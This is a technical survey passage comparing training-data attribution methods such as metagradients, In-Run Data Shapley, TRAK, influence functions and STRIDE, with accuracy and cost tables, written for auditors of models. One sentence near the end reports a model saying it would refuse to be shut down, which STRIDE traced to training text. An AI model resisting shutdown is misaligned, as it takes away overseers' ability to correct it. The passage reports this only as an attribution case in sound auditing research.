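MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, uses REPLAY to predict the effect of removing training examples. Its LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the approximate methods TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same graph.

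These tests cover a complete training run only for the image classifier. For both language models, Gemma-2B and a GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, MAGIC analysed only training that took place after the main training had finished.

In practice, computing one metagradient takes three to five times as long as training the model. For the ResNet-9, it took 15 minutes on one A100. One backward pass scores all 50,000 training pictures for a single query, which replaces 50,000 retraining runs. But each query needs its own pass, so a hundred queries take 300 to 500 times as long as training. Retrained models can be reused for any number of queries, so retraining once for every picture would become faster somewhere between 10,000 and 17,000 queries.

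### The training recipe

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly constant when the examples' weights change by a realistic amount. If doubling a small change in an example's weight doesn't roughly double the effect, predictions that add up individual scores can't be accurate. Engstrom and colleagues found that many standard training recipes don't meet this condition and often produce metagradients that are infinite or useless.

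They measure the problem by training a model three times. The first run uses the original data, the second adds a little random noise to the training pictures, and the third adds twice as much. For each parameter, they check whether the second increase in noise moved it in the same direction as the first. The result is an average between −1 and 1 that gives more weight to parameters that moved further. They call a training recipe with a high average "metasmooth".

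For ResNet-9, widening the network, scaling down the final output, and normalising the numbers inside the network before each ReLU instead of after it raised the smoothness. The smoothest versions were still nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. Ilyas and Engstrom's simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the metagradient then does not cover the data from those steps.

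A developer who wants to audit a model later can choose a smooth recipe before training begins, but an outside auditor cannot. If the recorded run was not smooth, retraining with a smooth recipe produces a different model, and its metagradients do not show how training examples affected the model in use.

### Many queries at once

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes by combining queries. If the auditor adds the gradients of two queries before the backward pass, the pass returns the sum of their two lists of scores. One pass can return any such combination, but the auditor can't recover the individual lists from it.

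The method therefore approximates each query's list as a mixture of the combinations it has measured. To find the right mixture, it needs the dot product of each query's unknown list with each measured one. In a forward pass, the auditor nudges all the training weights at once in proportion to a measured list and follows the effect through training to the final parameters. The dot product of the resulting change in the parameters with each query's gradient is exactly the number needed, so one pass per measured list is enough for all the queries.

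The auditor still has to decide which combinations to measure, and Chen and colleagues propose two rules. MAGE selects combinations in which the queries' gradients are large, to recover as much of the complete table of scores as possible. SPELL treats every query as equally important, however large its scores are.

Both rules were tested on a ResNet-9 with 10 million parameters and on a GPT-2-style model with 92 million, which was fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories. Their predictions for 500 queries were compared with results from 300 models retrained without a random 1% of the data.

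| Backward passes for 500 queries | ResNet-9: LDS with MAGE | ResNet-9: LDS with SPELL | Language model: LDS with MAGE | Language model: LDS with SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SPELL keeps less than two fifths of the accuracy with a tenth of the passes, and about half with a fifth of the passes. A better rule for choosing combinations could not raise the accuracy much. Chen and colleagues used the exact scores, which an auditor would not have, to calculate a near-ideal set of 50 combinations, and it reached only 0.39 for the ResNet-9. The queries' lists of scores apparently differ too much for 50 combinations to represent them.

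MAGE's results show that a good overall match can be misleading. With 100 passes on the ResNet-9, its table of scores was within 16% of the exact one by the usual measure of distance, but its LDS was only 0.34. A few queries with very large scores dominate the distance, so it can be small even when MAGE reproduces the scores for most other queries badly.

Chen and colleagues say the methods add no overhead, but they give no running times, and each backward pass also needs a forward pass through training. Fifty backward passes alone would take as long as 150 to 250 training runs at the rate Ilyas and Engstrom measured. An auditor with a few important queries would do better to use the passes to compute exact answers to those. Sketching makes more sense for a survey of many queries in which no single answer has to be reliable.

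### Limits over a full training run

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. For their 86-million-parameter model, they tried to calculate metagradients over all 30,518 training steps. The sensitivity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backward, and 44.7% of the training blocks ended up with infinite or undefined scores.

This happens because the largest number in the usual 32-bit format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A quantity that starts near 1 and grows by 0.5% per step passes this limit after about 17,800 steps, which would leave roughly the first 42% of the run without usable scores.

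A format with a larger range would prevent the overflow but probably wouldn't make the predictions accurate. Even at 0.4% per step, the sensitivity would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵² over the run. If the derivative held at any distance from the recorded run, an early change to the model far too small for the computer to represent would change the final loss enormously. The real loss cannot change that much, so the derivative must be accurate only extremely close to the recorded run, and removing a block of text moves the model much further away than that.

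Lee and colleagues also repeated the calculation with the size of the sensitivity capped. All the scores were then finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. With just 12 retrained models per seed, neither value differs reliably from zero. Stronger damping in the optimizer did not solve the problem either, and in one case the model stopped learning arithmetic.

Scores were much more accurate for short stretches of training. With 512 blocks per step, the scores for the 86-million-parameter model had an LDS of 0.90 to 0.99. The LDS fell to −0.08 with a stretch of 400 steps, and to 0.08 with batches of 64 blocks. The longer stretches also had smaller batches, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of batch size. Among the larger model's four stretches described in the previous section, scores were least accurate for the one that began when the model was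 just starting to solve the test problems.

An auditor could divide a long run into such stretches, but the score for a block would then give its effect on the model at the end of the stretch, not at the end of training. To find the effect at the end of training, the auditor would have to carry it through all the later stretches, which is the calculation that failed.

Even accurate scores describe only the run they come from, since the previous section found correlations of at most 0.09 between runs. A developer who plans to retrain with a new seed could average the metagradients of several runs, as Ilyas and Engstrom suggest. If the typical correlation between two runs were 0.05, the developer would have to average about 34 runs to reach a correlation of 0.8 with the true average effect. Each metagradient takes three to five times as long to compute as a training run, so a single query would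 take as long as 100 to 170 training runs.

### Removing a large group

A metagradient is a slope measured where every training example has a weight of 1. To predict the effect of removing examples, the auditor follows that slope in a straight line until those examples' weights reach 0. Removing more examples extends the line, so it can depart further from the real curve.

Suppose a model outputs the average of its training labels, ten of which are 1 and ten of which are 0. The output is 0.5, and the metagradient of each example with label 1 is 0.025.

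| Examples with label 1 removed | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.474 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 |

The derivative is exact in every row. The prediction goes wrong because each removal makes the remaining examples with label 1 more important, and a derivative measured on the full data cannot account for that change.

Near-duplicates make the error much larger. In the previous section's example with two copies of A, the metagradient of each copy is about 0.01. The predicted effect of removing both is therefore 0.02, but the actual effect is 2.00.

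In real models, the decline in accuracy depends on the kind of training. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, exact metagradients for the ResNet-9 had an LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5%. For the fine-tuned language model, the score stayed above 0.99 in both cases, perhaps because fine-tuning changed that model less.

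All these tests removed random groups. A random 1% of the data will rarely contain every copy of a repeated text, so the tests tend to miss the cases where the straight-line approximation is least accurate. An auditor usually wants to remove related examples, such as everything by one author or from a suspicious source. The LDS is likely to overstate how accurate predictions are for such groups.

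The auditor could improve the prediction by averaging metagradients calculated at several points between full weight and removal, much as supersampling averages the query's gradient within a training step. If the run is smooth at all these points, the members' shares add up to the real effect of removing the group. In the example with two copies, each copy's share would be 1.00. But every point requires another training run and backward pass, so the method makes sense only if the auditor needs to divide the joint effect among the members.

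Retraining once without the group, using the same random start and batch order, is a faster way to find the joint effect. It takes about as long as the original training, which is a third to a fifth of the time needed for one metagradient, and the auditor can use the retrained model to answer every query about that group without approximation. Metagradients are more useful earlier, when the auditor has thousands of possible groups and needs to decide which ones are worth a retraining run.

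## Which cheaper methods exist, and how much accuracy do they give up?

An auditor who has too many queries to run metagradients for each one can use faster methods, which save time by ignoring part of what happened in training. Some score each training step as if it had no effect on later steps, some keep only a compressed copy of each gradient, and others use only the finished model.

### Scoring examples during training

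Scoring examples during training saves an auditor from having to process them all again afterward. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that does this, called In-Run Data Shapley. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's profit among its members. Each member receives the average amount by which the profit rises when they join, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. The shares add up to the whole profit.

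Earlier researchers applied this rule to whole training runs, which meant retraining on very many subsets of the data. Wang and colleagues apply it to one training step at a time. The members are the examples in the batch, and the "profit" is the change in the query's loss when only some of them are used in the update. A batch of 16 has 65,536 subsets, so Wang and colleagues approximate the loss with a simpler function, for which the average over all orders has a short formula.

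The first-order version treats the query's loss as a straight line. Its scores are the same as TracIn's per-step scores with the sign reversed. The second-order version also includes curvature:

share of example k = −η × ∇L_query · ∇Lₖ + (η²/2) × ∇Lₖ · H × (sum of ∇Lⱼ over the batch)

where H is the Hessian of the query's loss and η is the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the θ² example, where the two examples contribute −0.3 and −0.1 to the update, the first-order shares are −0.6 and −0.2. The curvature of θ² is 2, so the second term adds ½ × 0.3 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the first example's share and 0.04 to the other's. The results, −0.48 and −0.16, are the exact shares from the per-step influence sum.

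The two methods agree whenever the curvature is constant along the step and training uses plain gradient descent. This gives some support for using a straight-line path in the per-step influence sum, a choice that otherwise looks arbitrary. Averaging over all the orders in which the examples could have been added to the update gives the same division of influence among them.

Wang and colleagues say that the curvature term reduces an example's credit if the training set contains many similar examples. However, the formula sums gradients only over the current batch, so a copy in another batch has no effect on the term. With 16 texts per batch, near-duplicates would rarely appear in the same one.

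### Dot products without separate gradients

Both versions need the dot product of each example's gradient with the query's gradient. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, each entry in the gradient is one number from the layer's input, a, times one number from b, the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of the two gradients therefore equals (a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂), where 1 marks the example and 2 the query, as it did for the last layer in FG-Trac.

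Suppose a₁ = (1, 2) and b₁ = (2, −1) for a training example, and a₂ = (3, 1) and b₂ = (1, 1) for the query. The full gradients are (2, −1, 4, −2) and (3, 3, 1, 1), and their dot product is 5. The shortcut multiplies the dot product of the a vectors by the dot product of the b vectors, which gives (3 + 2) × (2 − 1) = 5 without building either full gradient. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shortcut needs about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

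An ordinary backward pass already computes a and b for every example. Wang and colleagues add the query to the batch, so a single pass provides everything needed for the first-order scores. The software then leaves the query out of the update, so it does not train the model. The second-order version needs one more backward pass per step.

The shortcut is less effective for text, because each token adds its own table to the gradient and the software must compare every token of the example with every token of the query. For sequences of T tokens, the shortcut saves memory only if the layer has more than 2T² weights. Wang and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a layer needed more than about 2.1 million weights. The largest matrices inside GPT-2 small's Transformer blocks have 2.4 million, and the rest fall below the limit. For those smaller layers, the software can build each example's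 gradient and then discard it. Larger models benefit more because their layers have many more weights.

The ICLR 2025 version of *Data Shapley in One Training Run* gives speeds for GPT-2 small on one A100. The last column is calculated from those speeds.

| Procedure | Examples per second | Time relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 1 |
| Training with first-order scores | 70.5 | 1.08 |
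| Training with second-order scores | 34.4 | 2.2 |
| First-order scores from separate gradients | 4.2 | 18 |
| Second-order scores from separate gradients | 1.8 | 42 |

The paper claims a speed-up of more than 30 times over separate gradients, but these figures give speed-ups of only 17 and 19 times. The first-order version's 8% overhead is still low, but it probably applies to a single query. If the test used batches of 16, as the main experiments did, one extra sequence would add about 6% to the work, and ten queries would add more than 60%. With larger batches, each query would add a smaller percentage.

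### What the in-run scores omit

Wang and colleagues checked their approximation on random subsets of GPT-2 batches. After discarding the most extreme fifth of the errors, they found that the first-order estimate of the change in loss was typically within 10% of the real change, and the second-order estimate within 4%. They also compared first-order scores at step 3,500 of a run with Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders. The typical difference was about 0.0003, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores were.

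These tests use the paper's definition of a step, plain gradient descent, but the GPT-2 run used AdamW. Wang and colleagues approximate AdamW with gradient descent because their shortcuts don't work with AdamW's divisor. The scores therefore don't add up to the change in loss during the real run, and the size of the gap is unknown. In the previous section's tests on language models, ignoring AdamW roughly halved the correlation with true removal effects.

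In-Run Data Shapley also leaves out what happens after each step, so its scores measure an example's contribution during training, not the effect of removing it. The scores can still be useful for selecting data. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of texts, and found that 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. When they removed those texts and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This result supports the scores for one very large group of texts, but it is weak evidence that the ranking of individual texts is right.

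Another test was to find the source of a text that GPT-4 had rewritten. When the new text shared only a general topic with the original, the original still ranked 146th on average among about 320,000 training texts. A method based on shared words ranked it around 21,000th. The averages cover only three sets of texts, and nobody retrained the model without the originals.

The main restriction for an auditor is that the queries must be known before training starts. The same four researchers, with James Zou, point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) that this rules out cases where the validation data are chosen afterward. Safety investigations are usually such cases, because they start with something the finished model did. Wang and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints instead, which brings back the problem of choosing which ones to use. If the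 developer kept a replayable record, the auditor could compute the scores during a replay, which would take about one more training run plus the overhead for the queries.

### Compressing gradients

An auditor who stores the training gradients doesn't need to know the queries in advance, but full gradients take up far too much space. Random projection replaces each gradient with a short list of numbers from which the auditor can still estimate dot products.

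Suppose a training example has the gradient (2, 1, 0, −1) and a query has the gradient (1, 3, 1, 0), so their dot product is 5. The auditor draws three random lists of +1s and −1s and takes the dot product of each list with each gradient.

| Random signs | Training example | Query | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, +1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

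The compressed gradients are (2, 2, 4) and (3, −1, 3). Multiplying their matching entries gives 6, −2 and 12, which average 5.3, close to the true value of 5. The average over all possible choices of signs is exactly 5, and using more lists of signs makes the estimate more reliable.

Going from four numbers to three saves little, but long gradients can be shortened far more because the accuracy hardly depends on their original length. With k random lists, the error in the cosine between two gradients is about 1/√k. For GPT-2 small, 4,096 numbers per gradient would give an error of about 0.016 and take up 16 kilobytes instead of half a gigabyte. The first section's 115 terabytes of gradients would shrink to 3.8 gigabytes. A training example whose gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the query's would stand out, but most examples probably have cosines much closer to zero, and the error would make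 their ranking unreliable.

Projection doesn't save computation, because the auditor must compute the full gradient before compressing it. The projection can take more operations than the gradient calculation. For GPT-2 small, multiplying the gradient by 4,096 lists of signs takes about 10¹² operations, while computing the gradient of a 1,024-token text takes 7.6 × 10¹¹.

### TRAK

When TRAK was introduced in 2023, the most accurate scores came from training tens of thousands of networks on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear formula to their outputs. Park and colleagues designed TRAK to reach similar accuracy with a handful of networks. It combines random projection with a simplified model of the network.

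They treat the trained network as if its output changed linearly with its parameters. For a two-category classifier, this turns the network into logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with the projected gradients as its inputs. A long-established formula estimates how logistic regression changes when one example is left out. An example gets a high score if its projected gradient is similar to the query's, after an adjustment for directions that many training examples share. The formula also multiplies the score by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's correct category, so an example that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence counts for very little.

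A linear approximation to one network is noisy, so TRAK averages its results over several independently trained networks. Park and colleagues report that on ResNet-9 and BERT, TRAK's accuracy is comparable to the retraining method's and it runs 100 to 1,000 times faster. The largest language model they tested had 300 million parameters.

TRAK averages over several trained networks, which makes it less suitable for auditing one particular run. If the auditor has to train ten networks, that takes ten times as long as the original training. The average also describes how the data affect a typical run, rather than the one being audited. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests on a single fixed run, TRAK did far worse than metagradients.

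### Sketching a gradient from its parts

TensorSketch, a form of random projection, compresses a layer's gradient faster by compressing its two factors separately. For each token, the gradient is a table of every entry of a, the layer's input, multiplied by every entry of b, the gradient at the layer's output. TensorSketch randomly flips the signs of some entries in a and adds each entry to one of k buckets, then does the same for b. Combining the two short lists of bucket totals gives the same result as sorting every product in the table into k buckets. For example, the product of an entry in bucket 3 of a and one in bucket 5 of b goes in bucket 8, and the numbering restarts from zero after the last bucket. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the method reads 3,840 numbers per token instead of forming 2.4 million products.

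*Step-Resolved Data Attribution for Looped Transformers* (2026) uses TensorSketch in a method called Step-Decomposed Influence. A looped Transformer refines its answer by sending it through the same layers several times. The "steps" are these passes, not training steps. Because all the passes use the same parameters, the gradient is a sum of one term per pass, and the method scores each term separately.

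This can expose effects that cancel in an ordinary score, for instance if a training example raises the output through the second pass and lowers it equally through the fifth. The paper reports such cancellation in experiments on algorithmic tasks and a looped chat model. The total is still no better at estimating the effect of removing an example, since the parts add up to the same influence score as before, apart from compression error.

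### Using only the finished model

Influence functions need neither checkpoints nor the order of the batches. They assume that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, and estimate how far that point would move if an example were missing:

change in output ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ × ∇Lₖ

where n is the number of training examples and every quantity comes from the final parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. Take the previous section's model, which outputs the average of ten labels of 1 and ten of 0. The curvature is 1, and an example with label 1 has a gradient of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The predicted change after its removal is −0.5/20 = −0.025, the same as the metagradient predicted.

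A trained neural network rarely sits at a unique lowest point of its loss, and the loss is nearly flat in many directions. Dividing by a curvature of 0.01 multiplies that part of the gradient by 100, and dividing by zero would make the result infinite. Researchers therefore add a small constant, called damping, to every curvature. The full table of curvatures is also too large to invert directly, so EK-FAC approximates it one layer at a time. It can reuse the result for every query, but its simplifying assumptions leave an error that more computation cannot remove.

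An iterative solver can remove the error, but slowly. At each round it corrects its estimate by

new estimate = old estimate − step size × (curvature × old estimate − gradient)

With a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 0.01, the correct answer is 100. With a step size of 1, the estimate starts at 0 and rises to 1, 1.99 and 2.97 in the first three rounds. It reaches 63 after 100 rounds and 99 after 459. A larger step size would speed this up but would make the solver unstable in steeper directions.

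*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two approaches in an algorithm called ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer and divides each correction by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature. Suppose EK-FAC estimates the curvature as 0.02 when it is actually 0.01, and the correct answer is 100. With a step size of 1, the first three answers are 50, 75 and 87.5, and the seventh is above 99. Real runs need smaller steps because the solver measures curvature on random batches, but ASTRA usually settled within 200 rounds.

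In many of the tests, influence functions with ASTRA had an LDS of about 0.5, and averaging over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. The models ranged from small networks for tabular data to ResNet-9 and a fine-tuned GPT-2. The gain for a convolutional network in the previous section was probably large because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for such networks. In another experiment, keeping only the directions with high curvature clearly lowered the LDS. Flat directions matter because displacements along them last longest, as in the calculation through later steps. Some compression methods may lose accuracy by discarding flat directions.

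Every query needs its own rounds of corrections. To find the most influential examples, the auditor also has to compute the gradient of every training example at the final parameters, which takes about one pass through the data. That adds little for a classifier trained for 24 passes. For a language model that saw each text once, it takes about as much computation as the whole training run, although many queries can share the pass.

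### Modelling behaviour directly

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid computing gradients for the model's own parameters. They choose a few hundred overlapping subsets of the training data and learn a small correction to the finished model's outputs for each subset, which they call a steering operator:

corrected scores = original scores + B(h) × aₖ

h is the list of activations in one of the model's layers. B is a small network that shortens this list and is the same for all subsets. aₖ is a matrix for subset k. The model itself stays unchanged. Each operator is trained to improve predictions on its subset's texts without changing predictions on other texts. A penalty also encourages the effects of different subsets to add up.

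For each query, the auditor applies every operator in turn and records how much the loss changes. The auditor then looks for scores for the individual examples that add up to these changes. STRIDE's largest experiment had only 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million training examples, so countless sets of scores would fit. Dagli and colleagues assume that only a few examples matter for each query, so they prefer solutions in which most scores are zero.

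Suppose seven examples each belong to a different combination of three subsets. If the three operators change the loss by 2, 0 and 2, the simplest explanation is one example with a score of 2 that belongs to only the first and third subsets. But two examples that each score 2, one in only the first subset and one in only the third, would produce the same changes. If thousands of related texts each influence a prediction slightly, STRIDE will probably credit a few of them and give the others a score of zero.

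STRIDE's training procedure doesn't use any retrained models, although Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as fitted to the results of actual retraining. Such fitting would give the scores a causal basis. Instead, an operator learns to do better on a subset's texts, which is closer to extra training on those texts than to removing them. The case for STRIDE therefore rests on its test results.

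The main test used language models of four sizes, trained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens, with 500 queries and 256 subsets of the training data. AirRep is a learned method that compares representations of texts, and LoGRA uses influence functions with compressed gradients. GTE is a general-purpose model for measuring how similar texts are.

| Method | LDS, 286M parameters | LDS, 537M | LDS, 897M | LDS, 1.38B |
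|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | |
| LoGRA | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |

STRIDE has the highest score at every size, but all the scores are low. GTE uses no information from the audited model, yet it comes within 0.04 of STRIDE at the largest size and beats LoGRA. Much of what these methods predict may just be that texts on the same subject help each other. Park and colleagues found similarity methods useless for predicting the outputs of retrained models, but they tested those methods on image classifiers and fine-tuned BERT.

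For the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one H100. Neither LoGRA nor AirRep could finish at this size, so Dagli and colleagues estimated from partial runs that LoGRA would have taken 52.3 hours and AirRep 116.1 hours. By these figures, STRIDE is about five times as fast as LoGRA and 11.7 times as fast as AirRep, though the researchers claim more than 12 times for AirRep. Training the model would take at least 42 hours on an H100 running at full speed, so STRIDE adds at most about a quarter to the training time.

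In fine-tuning tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, STRIDE had a higher LDS than AirRep on two sets of instructions and a lower one on the other two. Models performed nearly the same whether their training data was chosen by STRIDE, AirRep, LoGRA or a simple word-matching method. Success in selecting data is therefore weak evidence that a method identifies causes.

In a test more relevant to an audit, Dagli and colleagues inserted mathematics problems from a benchmark into the training data to simulate a leak, then searched for the copies. LoGRA found 62.1% of them, and LoGRA together with STRIDE found 74.2%. Some of the gain may come from examining more candidates, since the combined search used candidates from both methods. AirRep found more copies than either, but it did about equally well whether or not the model had memorised the problem. It mostly matched identical text, which shows that a problem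 was in the data but not that the model learned from it.

In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that it would refuse to be shut down, and STRIDE traced this answer to advice for federal contractors during a government shutdown. The shared word makes it hard to tell whether the advice influenced the answer or only resembled it, and only retraining could show which.

### Comparing the methods

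The LDS depends on the model, the data, the share of examples removed and the noise in the retrained models, so an LDS of 0.5 for ASTRA and 0.167 for STRIDE does not mean that ASTRA is three times as accurate. In Dagli and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, LoGRA scored 0.069 on one dataset and 0.248 on another with the same base model. TRAK scored 0.05 in Eichin and colleagues' ResNet-9 experiment and about 0.25 in Ilyas and Engstrom's, which removed far fewer examples and held the random seed fixed.

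Running times are also hard to compare because they depend on the hardware and the number of queries. On a very small model, methods designed to use less compute may save little time, as Eichin and colleagues' timings on MNIST showed. A fair ranking would need all the methods to score the same queries for the same retrained models.

The numbers below all come from Dagli and colleagues' experiment with the 1.38-billion-parameter model, and the times for LoGRA and AirRep are extrapolated. Cells are empty where no comparable measurement exists.

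| Method | LDS | Computing time (hours) | Peak GPU memory (GB) | Required records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.167 | 9.9 | 8.4 | Final model and training data |
| LoGRA | 0.114 | 52.3 | 17.7 | Final model and training data |
| AirRep | | 116.1 | 6.0 | Training data and a trained scoring model |
| GTE | 0.128 | 3.0 | 7.0 | Training data |
| In-Run Data Shapley | | | | Access to the training run or a replay, with the queries already chosen |
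| TRAK | | | | Training data and preferably several trained models |
| Step-Decomposed Influence | | | | Training data and saved parameters of a looped model |
| Influence functions with ASTRA | | | | Final model and training data |
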